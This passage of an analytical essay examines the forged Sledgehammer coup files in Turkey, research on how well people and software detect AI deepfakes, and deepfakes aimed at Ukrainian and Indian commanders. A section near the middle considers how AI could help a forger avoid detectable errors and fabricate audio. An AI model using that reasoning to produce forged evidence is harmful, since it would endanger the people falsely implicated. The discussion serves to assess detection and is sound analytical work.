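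The best-known sign of forgery was a reference to Calibri, a font first released in 2006, in the raw data of the main plan. On screen, the plan looked like an ordinary document of its time, in the Arial typeface and an old Word format, but Microsoft Office 2007 leaves traces in a file even when someone saves it in an older format. Abdurrahman Başbuğ, a defendant and software engineer, raised the point in court in March 2012. Arsenal Consulting (2012), an American firm that Doğan's lawyer had hired that February, checked the Office documents on the three disputed CDs for anything suspicious and found Office 2007 traces in 76 of the documents. Two academics at Yıldız Technical University in Istanbul found 80 files that depended on later software.

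Arsenal also examined the Gölcük hard drive and found that 120 files and folders with apparent dates of April 2004 were added after the navy last used it in July 2009. Someone had apparently connected the drive to a computer with its clock set back, copied the files and returned the drive. According to Rodrik, it had fresh fingerprints that matched none of the defendants.

### Why the judges were not persuaded

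The trial court accepted that the contradictions existed but did not accept that they pointed to forgery. The Constitutional Court later summarized its reasons.

| Objection from the defence | Trial court's answer |
|---|---|
| Files dated 2003 contained traces of Office 2007 | An old file opened in newer software can look as if someone wrote it there |
| Sketches used street names that became official after 2007 | Residents had used those names for 40 or 50 years |
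| One file named a ship that joined the fleet in 2005–06 | The navy could have chosen the name once it had a contract |
| Files contained other information from after 2003 | The plotters had kept their plans up to date |
| File details and authors' names were inconsistent | The plotters may have planted mistakes to use in their defence |

The answers about the streets and the ship are reasonable taken alone, but the one about updating fails because of the dates on CD 11. Someone burned that disc in a single session, apparently on 5 March 2003, and every file on it had an earlier last-saved date. If the plotters had revised a file in 2007, both the file and the disc should have had later dates, unless someone had falsified the clock.

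The court relied on police experts who had confirmed that the files' dates came before the disc's date. But a forger who sets back a computer's clock produces consistent dates, so this check could not distinguish a genuine disc from a backdated one.

The suggestion that the mistakes were deliberate closely resembles Bertillon's theory about Dreyfus. It is not impossible, but it assumes that plotters careful enough to prepare an alibi also left their own names throughout the plans. It also makes any error useless to the defence, because if a real plotter is as likely as a forger to leave an anachronism, no number of anachronisms can help a judge decide whether the plans were forged.

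The judges also complained that the defence experts argued like lawyers, and concluded that they were not impartial. The court refused to appoint a new panel or to hear the two commanders who, by its own account, had helped to stop the coup. In Al-Monitor's *Landmark ruling frees Turkish officers in Sledgehammer case*, a defence lawyer said that the court had ignored 26 expert reports.

### Why commentators believed the plan

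The Turkish army had overthrown governments before, and in 1997 it had forced out an Islamist-led one, with Doğan playing a prominent part. Rumours of a coup had circulated in 2003 and 2004. Many liberal writers regarded the army as the main obstacle to democracy and admired *Taraf* for challenging it, and the plan did not surprise them.

False reports strengthened that belief. Rodrik recalls that *Taraf* repeatedly described the documents as signed when none were. He also recalls that newspapers linked to the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whose followers held many posts in the police and courts, wrongly reported that investigators had traced the CDs to military computers. Yasemin Çongar, one of *Taraf*'s editors, later defended her judgement by saying that the plans were too detailed to be fake. Detail was poor evidence of authenticity even in 2010, and it is worse evidence now that language models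 can produce it with almost no effort.

Alper Görmüş, a *Taraf* columnist who did engage with the evidence, first argued that the anachronisms were not real, then that they came from updates, and then that the plotters had planted them. He eventually said that he was resisting the idea that the army had done nothing wrong since 2002. But an army could dislike an elected government, and some of its generals could even discuss removing it, without having written these files.

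### Conviction, acquittal and a second conviction

On 21 September 2012 the trial court sentenced Doğan and two other retired commanders to 20 years in prison and sentenced more than 300 others. The Constitutional Court counted 325 convictions and 36 acquittals. This is the figure to use because it matches the result of the appeal in October 2013, when judges upheld 237 convictions and reversed 88. DW's *Verdicts confirmed* (2013) reported the same two numbers at the time. Other counts differ. On the day of the verdict, the Los Angeles Times' *Turkish ex-military officers sentenced in Sledgehammer case* reported 34 acquittals, which would mean 331 convictions out of 365. In 2021 Turkish Minute gave the number convicted as 236, which is the number acquitted at the retrial.

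The Constitutional Court ruled unanimously on 18 June 2014 that the trial had been unfair. It did not decide whether the files were forged. It found that the trial judges had not adequately answered serious expert evidence, had treated the two sides' experts unequally, and had wrongly refused to hear the two commanders. The officers went free within days.

A new court began the retrial in November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Sledgehammer coup plot case digital data to be reexamined* reported that the court rejected the existing expert reports on the digital data and appointed three specialists from Istanbul Technical University. A separate report in December found that a machine had produced the "handwriting" on two of the CDs. Commentators had attributed it to one of the accused generals. On 31 March 2015 the prosecutor told the court that an expert report had shown that the digital data was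 false, and the court acquitted all 236 defendants. In its full ruling, the court found that all the main evidence was fake and that someone could have planted it physically as well as digitally, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Turkey's landmark coup case was fake, court says*. A week later a court acquitted another 62 officers, as JURIST reported in *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot* (2015).

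The main forensic findings were already available in 2012, but by 2014 the position of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, had changed. He had once appeared to vouch that the plot was real. He then fell out with his former ally, the Gülen movement, after prosecutors he linked to it began investigating his circle for corruption. *Court acquits all 236 suspects in Sledgehammer coup trial* (Şahin, 2015) reports that in March 2015 Erdoğan, by then president, said Gülenist infiltrators had deceived the whole nation. Rodrik suspects that the Constitutional Court's ruling reflected this political change. The ruling's reasons are sound whatever prompted it, but the appeal judges could have relied on the same reasons in 2013.

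Rodrik blames Gülen's followers for the forgeries, as the government now does, and the movement denies it. Rodrik's best evidence is that in 2009 a junior serviceman at an air base in Kayseri confessed to placing forged documents on a military computer for a contact in the movement. The military prosecutor who took the confession, Colonel Zeki Üçok, was then convicted of obtaining it by hypnosis and became a Sledgehammer defendant. The Kayseri incident suggests who had the method and the motive in 2010, but it doesn't show who made the Sledgehammer files. In 2025 Turkey's highest criminal court sentenced three former appeal judges to almost 13 months in prison each for abusing their office in the case, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's top court sentences 3 former judges in controversial coup trial*.

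Prosecutors challenged seven of the acquittals, including Doğan's. In 2021 an appeal court overturned those seven, relying on the seminar tapes rather than the disputed files. A lower court convicted six of the men in 2023 (the seventh had died), and the appeal court upheld their sentences in April 2025, as reported in Turkish Minute's *Turkey's top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers*. Doğan received six years and eight months.

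The tapes are genuine, so no test for forgery can settle the dispute over what they mean. The appeal court concluded that the officers were agreeing on the detention of politicians and a new national government, while the defence argued that they were responding to an imaginary crisis. Rodrik concedes that some officers broke military rules by naming real AKP politicians, and that Doğan thought the scenario might one day come true. But 15 observers from Ankara attended and reported nothing improper.

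### What the case did to the command

On 29 July 2011 Turkey's chief of the general staff and the commanders of its army, navy and air force stepped down in protest at the imprisonment of their colleagues. The head of the gendarmerie, Necdet Özel, stayed and soon became chief of the general staff. By March 2012, according to a *New Yorker* report that Genser and Fletcher quote, about 15 percent of the country's serving generals and admirals were on trial for plotting against the government. That August, before any verdict, the Supreme Military Council forcibly retired 40 generals and admirals, 34 of whom were defendants in the Sledgehammer case.

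The acquittals could not undo this. Al-Monitor's *Turkish justice 'sledgehammered'* (2015) reports that the 236 people acquitted included 86 generals and admirals, some already retired, and that most of the 236 had spent three to five years in jail. Rodrik writes that the leaks made officers suspicious of one another and that fear of the next indictment paralysed them. That is plausible, but he offers no survey or military assessment as evidence. The commanders resigned instead of rebelling. They faced trial and prison rather than execution, which fits the earlier argument that milder punishment gives officers less reason to attempt a coup.

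Many people in Turkey believe that Gülen's followers moved into the vacated posts and used them in the failed coup of July 2016. If they are right, the forged evidence of a coup plot helped bring about a real coup attempt. Courts have convicted many senior officers over the 2016 attempt. They sentenced 59 people, including former admirals, over events at the naval command in Gölcük alone, where the planted hard drive was found, according to Anadolu Agency's *Darbe girişiminde Kocaeli'deki Donanma Komutanlığında yaşananların hesabı mahkemelerde soruldu*. But these convictions do not show how the officers got their posts.

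The claim is credible but unproven. To establish the link, a researcher would have to match each vacated post to the officer who filled it and to that officer's conduct in 2016, then compare the officers who joined the coup attempt with those who stayed loyal. The comparison is necessary because the trials removed so many commanders that a large share of the generals serving in 2016, on either side, had probably benefited. The movement denies any part in the coup attempt, and the courts that tried the accused belonged to a state that had dismissed more than 4,000 judges and prosecutors over alleged links to the movement.

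### What a better forger would have changed

A careful forger with today's AI could avoid some of the Sledgehammer errors. The hospital, the drug company and the youth union all had public histories, so Pınar Doğan was able to find many of the anachronisms with an ordinary search engine. An AI system could check thousands of names against their dates before anyone released a file. It could also imitate handwriting with more natural variation than the copied letters on the CDs.

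The officers' movements would be much harder to get right, because the records of them were not public. These records included Büyüksağnak's passport and a ship's logbook that placed two other defendants in Israel. The Sledgehammer forgers got these details wrong even though they had obtained genuine discs and tapes, evidently with help from inside the military.

Traces left by software and hardware could still help expose some forgeries. They come from the programs and machines used rather than from the text, so better writing does not remove them. A technically skilled forger might anticipate the tests that experts used in 2012 but could not be sure of anticipating every later one. The physical history of the storage devices would also remain useful. Nobody traced the CDs to a military computer, and the Gölcük drive was already out of use when the files were added. A digital fingerprint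 of a disc, which Arsenal describes as a way to authenticate a copy, shows only that nothing has changed since investigators took the fingerprint, so it would not have exposed forged files already on the disc.

Forging more files also raises the chance of a detectable error. CD 11 held about 150 files that were not on the undisputed discs. If, for illustration, all of them were false and each had a 1 percent chance of containing a checkable error, the chance of at least one such error would be 78 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). If AI cut the rate to 0.1 percent, the chance would fall to 14 percent. Forging a single message to implicate one general would be far less risky than forging enough files to implicate hundreds of officers.

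Forgeries without errors would probably have made little difference to the 2012 Sledgehammer verdict, because the judges convicted despite the errors. They might have made more difference in 2014 and 2015. The Constitutional Court relied heavily on the expert reports, and the prosecutor at the retrial asked for acquittals because the data was demonstrably false. Without the errors, the defence would still have had the alibis, testimony from the two commanders and the lack of signatures, which might have been enough for a court willing to listen.

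Synthetic audio could have filled the largest gap in the prosecution's case. The genuine tapes contained no mention of Sledgehammer, so the prosecutors had to argue that the seminar was a disguised rehearsal. A forger could now add a recording of Doğan naming the plan. Detection software might miss the forgery, but a court could also compare the recording with the First Army's own, if it had kept them, and ask the 162 participants and the observers from Ankara what they had heard.

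## Experiments on whether people and software can spot AI forgeries

Critics of the Sledgehammer files could point to a font and a hospital name that did not exist in 2003. A short recording of a general may contain no details that are as easy to check, and the first people to hear it may be able to judge it only by ear or with software.

Researchers test whether people can spot AI forgeries by showing them a mix of genuine and AI-made material and asking which is which. When half of the items are fake, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, covering 56 papers, found an average accuracy of about 56 percent, which was not reliably better than guessing. Tests published in 2026 have found accuracy from 37.5 to 85 percent, depending largely on what people had to judge.

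### Cloned voices

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested clones of real speakers made with a commercial system. Listeners judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated about 60 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is more worrying for a general, because a ruler who hears a secret recording will probably ask whether it sounds like the general before asking whether it is AI-generated. An aide who has worked with the general for years might do better than these listeners.

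Other results are similar. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies of voice clones find accuracy between 60 and 80 percent, though one study of university students found only 42 percent. Native speakers of the language do better, but people with a computing education do not. Training sessions helped in one study, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin where hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely raised accuracy above 73 percent. Listeners in a newer study found voice clones just as realistic as recordings of people, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*.

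The lowest accuracy, 37.5 percent, comes from a test with scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short calls to 22 people. Two AI voices from the company Play.ht read half of them, and two human speakers read the same scripts. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with some confidence. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI clips contained. The result may partly reflect the particular voices used, since there were only two of each kind. Neither AI voice imitated a real person.

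### Video

People do slightly better than chance at identifying video that AI has generated from scratch. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 from Google's Veo 3 and two other generators. Average accuracy was 60 percent. Participants did better on historical and film scenes than on nature footage, which they often mistook for AI.

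*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a much larger test, which used videos of real-world crises and fakes from nine sources. Three reviewers judged each of the 17,850 videos and could answer "uncertain". They recognized generated video 60 percent of the time, with large differences between generators, and genuine video 72 percent of the time. They mistook genuine video for generated video 23 percent of the time. So people looking for fakes also reject a good deal of real footage, which would help a real plotter.

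Face swaps seem to be easier to spot. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 200 people on two collections of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. Participants were right 74 percent of the time on YouTube clips and 78 percent on phone videos of people doing ordinary things at home, and when they were wrong, they had usually accepted a fake as real.

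Postiglione and colleagues averaged the ratings of the about six people who viewed each video, giving more weight to the more accurate viewers. This raised accuracy to 89 percent on the YouTube clips and 93 percent on the phone videos, and cut the share of confident but badly wrong verdicts from between 17 and 19 percent to under 2 percent. A ruler could get much of this benefit by showing a recording to half a dozen people separately. But the participants had no reason to care what the others thought, whereas aides who fear the ruler may all give the answer they think he wants.

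Confidence in spotting forgeries is also a poor reason to trust someone's judgment. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested people on 42 videos, half from recent AI generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Those who overestimated their ability to spot AI video were more willing to share videos. This is only a correlation, and the videos were about health, the environment and entertainment, but a military aide who overestimates his ability to spot forgeries may likewise be quick to send one up the chain of command.

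### Photographs, documents and letters

People have done best at spotting forgeries when judging portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people each judged 20 faces, a mix of real photographs and images from the July 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85 percent of the time. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalysed the data, people recognized 89 percent of the Imagen 3 faces and 80 percent of the ChatGPT faces as AI-generated. About two-thirds of participants looked for a painting-like quality, a clue that may disappear as generators improve.

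That reanalysis also found that the best general-purpose AI models now beat young adults at the task, although people are still better at knowing when they might be wrong. Portraits may be unusually easy. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) cites an accuracy of 61 percent for images in general and says the best detection software does much better.

These figures can't be applied to a scanned memorandum or a letter in an officer's style. A scan is mostly text, and researchers have built a separate benchmark for testing detectors on text-rich images, TextFake, cited in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026). For text itself, Diel and colleagues found that people were right 52 percent of the time on average. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, describes a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance on images,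 audio or text.

Tests of this kind measure whether people or software can tell that a machine produced a text, but an investigator needs to know whether a document is genuine. Major Henry forged his letter against Dreyfus by hand, so an AI detector could have correctly classified it as human-written and still missed the forgery. An innocent officer might also use a chatbot to draft a genuine memorandum. In a better experiment, readers would try to tell an officer's real letters from AI imitations, and some of those readers would know the officer well.

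### Why detection software fails on unfamiliar files

Developers test a detector on files of known origin that they did not use to train it. The detector gives each file a score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which a file counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. A single accuracy figure can hide this tradeoff, so a buyer needs to know both the detector's sensitivity (the share of fakes it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of genuine files it flags).

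Postiglione and colleagues trained 32 detector designs on three collections of videos, producing 95 working detectors. On the YouTube clips, average accuracy was 61 percent, but some detectors had already seen similar fakes because one of the training collections came from the same source as those clips. On the home videos, accuracy fell to 54 percent, barely better than guessing. A different threshold for calling a video fake would not have helped much, because a randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine video only 58 percent of the time.

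The detectors usually erred by flagging genuine videos as fake, whereas people tended to accept fakes as genuine. Averaging the detectors' scores raised accuracy to 87 percent on the YouTube clips but only 61 percent on the home videos, which suggests that many of them failed in the same way. Combining human and software ratings gave 94 percent accuracy on the YouTube clips, better than either alone, but on the home videos it was no more accurate than people alone.

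A detector learns the statistical traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* that detectors trained on images from generative adversarial networks often miss images from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. Gazis and colleagues call this failure to generalize the field's central open problem.

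Social media and messaging services routinely compress and re-encode files, which can erase or distort the traces that detection software relies on. A file that has passed through several phones before it reaches a palace will probably have lost some of these traces.

Detection also depends on what a video shows and how it was filmed. In early 2025 an American judge sent Postiglione's team a video of himself chopping wood, and they replaced his face with those of two volunteers. The detectors they tried could not identify the fakes. The researchers suspect this was because the camera moved, the judge was far away, and his axe-swinging sometimes hid part of the face. A video supposedly filmed in secret at a plotters' meeting would probably have some of the same features.

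Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, asked professional investigators to test six free tools on genuine, tampered and AI-generated images without knowing which were which. Forensic tools caught most fakes but flagged many genuine images, while AI classifiers did the reverse. An investigator who wanted a particular answer could therefore often get it by choosing the tool. The human evaluators did better than every tool. *Ctrl Alt Deceit* (DFRWS, 2026), a presentation on police forensics, reports that confirming whether a suspected deepfake is genuine takes longer than ordinary analysis.

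### How many alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose a security service screens 10,000 recordings a year, of which 10 are forged. Its detector catches 90 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings, much better than the average detector in Postiglione and colleagues' tests. It would flag 9 forgeries and about 500 genuine recordings, so 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

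The same detector is far more useful on files that investigators already have good reason to doubt.

| | Routine screening | Doubtful files only |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings checked | 10,000 | 200 |
| Forged | 10 | 100 |
| Forgeries flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Genuine recordings flagged | about 500 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 98 percent | 5 percent |

A second detector with the same error rates would cut the 500 false alarms to about 25, while still catching 8 of the 10 forgeries. This only works if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to poor lighting or heavy compression, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. A service that investigates hundreds of false alarms may also start ignoring alarms.

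A recording that passes the test can still be forged. Among the 200 doubtful files, the detector passes 95 genuine recordings and 10 forgeries, so nearly 10 percent of those that pass are fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this remaining doubt as a measure of the liar's dividend. If π is the share of recordings that are forged, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the doubt about a recording that passes is

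D = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

If a new generator cut the detector's sensitivity from 90 to 50 percent, D would rise from about 10 percent to 34 percent. A guilty officer could then claim much more plausibly that a recording that had passed the test was forged.

### Does crying "fake" work?

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, beginning in February 2021, to test whether people accept such an excuse. Each participant learned, through text or video, of a real, embarrassing statement by one of four politicians. In most of the experiments, some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false and either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or blamed opponents. Others saw no reply.

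Both excuses worked against text. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read the story with no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read an excuse. Against video, only one of four comparisons found a clear benefit, which came from blaming opponents in an experiment just after the November 2022 elections. Fact-checking can remove the benefit, according to *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research.

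The excuses increased support for politicians but did not consistently make people doubt the story itself. They may help an accused officer less, because a ruler who believes that a general is plotting is unlikely to keep him in command, while a voter can believe that a politician said something offensive and still support him.

A later experiment did find that falsely calling a real video a deepfake can help a politician. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. The participants were from a German sample and mostly students, so few would have known the politicians. They then read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a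 seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after claiming the video was fake, but about 3.0 after apologizing. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

The two results are compatible. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno compared the excuse for a video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the video is real and admits a fault. Some of the difference Grohmann and colleagues found may come from the damage done by apologizing. Attitudes may also have changed between 2021 and 2024 as people heard more about deepfakes.

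A guilty officer would probably find it easier to disown written messages than a recording, though this difference may shrink as people become familiar with fake video. A loyal officer's true denial sounds the same as a guilty officer's false one. These experiments tested only false denials, so they don't show whether a true one would be more convincing.

### Intelligence analysts and military planners

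Before training, professional analysts seem to have no great advantage over the public in spotting AI-generated images. In 2024 Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, who judged 40 images, attended a half-hour training session and then judged 40 more. The fakes came from diffusion models of the time, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and the analysts had no time limit. They were right 72 percent of the time before the training, while members of the public had scored about 75 percent on the larger set from which the images came. Analysts with more than a year of forensic experience did not do clearly better than those with less than a year, although those with none did worse.

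The training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 15. Most of the gain came from genuine images, about a third of which the analysts had at first called fake. Accuracy rose by 14 points on genuine images but by only 4 points on AI-generated ones, and the smaller gain could easily have been chance. The training would therefore have made analysts less likely to dismiss a genuine photograph of a plot, but it is much less clear that it would have helped them recognize a forged photograph incriminating a loyal officer.

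In a NATO exercise in late 2025, military planners received verified reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat, along with a fake news video that indicated the opposite. According to Kyra Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, they repeatedly preferred the video and ordered military action. Rauschenbach works for Reality Defender, which made the fakes and sells software to detect them. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* relies on the company's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

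Rauschenbach doesn't give the number of planners or any results from a group that received the reports without the video. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many planners would have attacked anyway, perhaps because they expected an exercise to include a war. The result is still worth following up because it suggests that people may disregard accurate information when shown a vivid fake under time pressure. However, the fake concerned an outside threat, not a colleague's loyalty.

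### Fakes about people the viewer already distrusts

A forgery might be more credible when it confirms a suspicion. Gazis and colleagues list confirmation bias among the reasons people accept deepfakes, and experiments using statements attributed to politicians offer some indirect evidence. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) used genuine and fake statements by Joe Biden, including a fake admission that politicians sometimes have to lie to get elected. Labels that identified the fakes helped most among people who disliked Biden, possibly because they had believed more of the fakes to begin with. If so, dislike made them easier to fool but did not prevent them from accepting a correction.

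Other experiments suggest that corrections work less well. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. In two of them, according to the supplement to their earlier version, *Seeing is Believing*, the video showed a fictional local politician talking quietly over a drink in a bar. Most participants relied on what they had heard when judging his guilt, even after being warned that the video was a deepfake.

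The effect also appears with real politicians. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. In the American version, fake audio made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear to sympathize with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. The fakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized they were fake. An officer might likewise remain under suspicion after investigators exposed a forged confession.

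None of these experiments put participants in a ruler's position. Voters who disliked Biden lost nothing if they misjudged a clip. A direct test might give participants different reasons to suspect a fictional general, show them the same forged recording, and penalize them for either keeping a traitor or dismissing a loyal officer. It still could not reproduce a ruler's fear of being killed in a coup.

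Accuracy figures from most detection tests are also hard to apply to real investigations. Participants know that some of the clips are fake, so they look harder than an aide who doesn't suspect forgery. They usually see both good and poor fakes, whereas a forger can discard the poor ones. However, participants have only the clip, while an investigator can also trace the file, question witnesses and check where the general was, as the Sledgehammer defence did with passport stamps. These checks take time, and a leader who expects a coup that night may arrest the general before anyone finishes them.

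## Synthetic media aimed at armed forces so far

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a purge that AI-forged evidence set off. Fakes of commanders have become common, though, and most are videos that anyone can watch. These are the main cases:

| Fake | Apparent maker | Who exposed it, and how fast | Reported effect on troops or officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, March 2022 | Pro-Russian hackers | Zelensky, within minutes | No confirmed surrenders |
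| General Zaluzhny urging a march on Kyiv, November 2023 | Russian Telegram channels | Ukraine's government, by the next day | No unit marched; Zelensky removed him three months later, apparently for other reasons |
| Ex-president Poroshenko recruiting for a revolt, January 2024 | Probably two Russian "pranksters" | The targets, during or soon after the call | Two former soldiers agreed to help |
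| General Burhan discussing attacks on civilians, March 2024 | Unknown | Sudanese fact-checkers, date unclear | None known |
| Indian service chiefs making damaging admissions, 2025–26 | Mostly accounts based in Pakistan | Fact-checkers and the government, often while the clips were still spreading | None known |
| Russian soldiers raising flags in uncaptured towns, 2026 | Russian units and bloggers | Ukrainian and independent analysts, in one case within a day | Two commanders reportedly dismissed |

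### Gabon's suspicious video

The table leaves out the incident that writers cite most often, because the video was probably real. On 31 December 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, gave a New Year's address on video after a long absence for medical treatment. His government had made vague and sometimes contradictory statements about his health. He moved stiffly in the video, and some people, including a political rival, called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising. Loyal forces stopped them within hours.

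A commentary from the Modern War Institute blames the coup attempt on the widespread belief that AI had produced the video, and says forensic tests later confirmed it was authentic. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports only that soldiers saw an opportunity in a period of instability, and that forensic work has not shown the video to be a deepfake. Byman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty alone may have led people to decide for themselves whether Bongo was fit to rule.

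The cautious version is more convincing. In their radio statement, the soldiers said the address had deepened doubts about whether Bongo could still govern, and a genuine video of a sick man would support that complaint as well as a fake would. The president would have been just as absent and the government just as evasive if nobody had ever heard of deepfakes. Showing that the deepfake theory caused the coup attempt would require evidence that the soldiers believed it and began planning only after 31 December.

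### Ukraine's president and his commanders

The fake surrender video of 16 March 2022 was part of a wider operation. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) described that day how hackers had also changed the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 to carry messages in Zelensky's name. After the video failed, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels admitted it was fake but boasted that it had still made some Ukrainian troops surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). Nobody has produced evidence that any did.

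The fakes of General Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, are the closest known match to forged evidence of disloyalty. On 7 November 2023, a Russian Telegram channel posted a video in which he seemed to accuse President Zelensky of killing the general's aide and planning to kill the general too. The faked Zaluzhny then told soldiers to leave their positions and march on Kyiv, the Kyiv Post reported.

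The forgers timed it well. The aide really had just been killed by an exploding birthday present. Earlier that evening a member of parliament had written on Facebook that the defence minister wanted Zaluzhny dismissed, then deleted the post after 20 minutes and called it a mistake.

A second video appeared less than six hours after the first. In it, "Zaluzhny" complained that the media had, as expected, called his appeal a deepfake. Byman and colleagues had warned that January about a planned series of fakes in which each denial leads to new "revelations". Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation exposed the fake on 8 November, according to Detector Media, but Myth Detector recorded another version spreading by 12–13 November.

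Zelensky gave no sign of believing the fakes. In an interview he described a Russian plan to create chaos inside Ukraine, code-named "Maidan 3" after the square at the centre of the country's 2014 uprising. He could also ask Zaluzhny directly, and a real plotter would be unlikely to announce a coup on a Russian Telegram channel. Ukrainian military intelligence thought the fakes were meant to demoralize society, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023), so the president may not have been their main audience.

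Full Fact's *'BBC' report about a supposed $53m payment to Ukrainian general is fake* confirms that Zelensky removed Zaluzhny in February 2024 and nominated him as ambassador to the United Kingdom. But rumours of a dismissal were circulating before the first video, and the two men had already disagreed in public about how the war was going. The forgers seem to have been exploiting a real rift. When reports of Zaluzhny's resignation spread in early 2024, they altered his genuine Armed Forces Day address to produce another call for a march on Kyiv, according to RBC-Ukraine. The videos may have made Zelensky slightly more uneasy about a popular general, but he probably would not have chosen a man he suspected of plotting a coup as an ambassador.

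Other fakes purported to show ordinary soldiers. In one, supposed members of the 117th Territorial Defence Brigade appealed to Zaluzhny to oust the government. In another, a man presented as a soldier from the 114th Brigade urged troops to march on Kyiv, according to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading fake videos featuring alleged Ukrainian soldier*. Both brigades replied that the people shown had never served with them. A brigade can quickly check whether someone served in it, but a fake that used a real soldier's face would have been harder to refute.

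In 2024, DFRLab concluded that AI did not yet outperform older tricks, such as hiring actors or putting real footage in a false context. It considered events only up to April 2024, before much better video generators appeared.

### A fake caller and genuine disloyal remarks

Someone also targeted Ukraine's foreign volunteers privately, using a fake of Petro Poroshenko, Zelensky's predecessor and rival. In the autumn of 2023 a European security company referred two former members of the International Legion for what seemed to be jobs, paying up to 12,000 euros a month, in a private battalion run by Poroshenko. One of them recommended it to a third. On a video call on 9 January 2024, the fake Poroshenko asked the three men about weak points in the line and about morale, called Zelensky a dictator, and asked whether they would stay with him in a fight against the government. Two agreed, and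 the other refused and hung up.

The Kyiv Independent's *Apparent Russian disinformation group posing as ex-president Poroshenko targets foreign fighters* links the operation to Vovan and Lexus, a Russian duo who trick public figures into embarrassing calls. The newspaper found that the caller had spliced together clips from an older prank video, which explained the frozen picture and repeated gestures. The fighters noticed these faults but blamed the connection, as the caller suggested. DFRLab nevertheless lists the case as AI deception.

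No forensic test would have cleared the two who agreed, because their faces, voices and words were genuine and only the caller was fake. An investigator who received just their half of the call would have had authentic evidence of disloyalty. One of the men said he hadn't wanted to anger a former president who might only be venting, and later went along to see what the caller would say. A suspicious security service might not accept that explanation. No commander had to decide what to do with the three men, because they had already left the Legion.

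### Indian generals and damaging admissions

India's military leaders have been frequent subjects of fakes since the country's brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. By that December, the Indian outlet BOOM had published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* reports that the targets included the heads of the army, navy and air force. The fakes showed officers admitting tactical mistakes or accusing the government of stirring up religious division in the ranks. One fake, which appeared hours after an Indian pilot died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show, showed the air force chief criticizing the government for buying Indian-made jets.

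Data from the social network X placed the main accounts in Pakistan, though this doesn't show who directed them. Some of the cloned voices used Urdu words, and the insignia and name tags were distorted. Pamposh Raina, who leads an Indian deepfake analysis unit, told BOOM that her team came to expect a fake whenever a military leader made a statement. The generals appeared in public more often after the conflict, which gave forgers more material.

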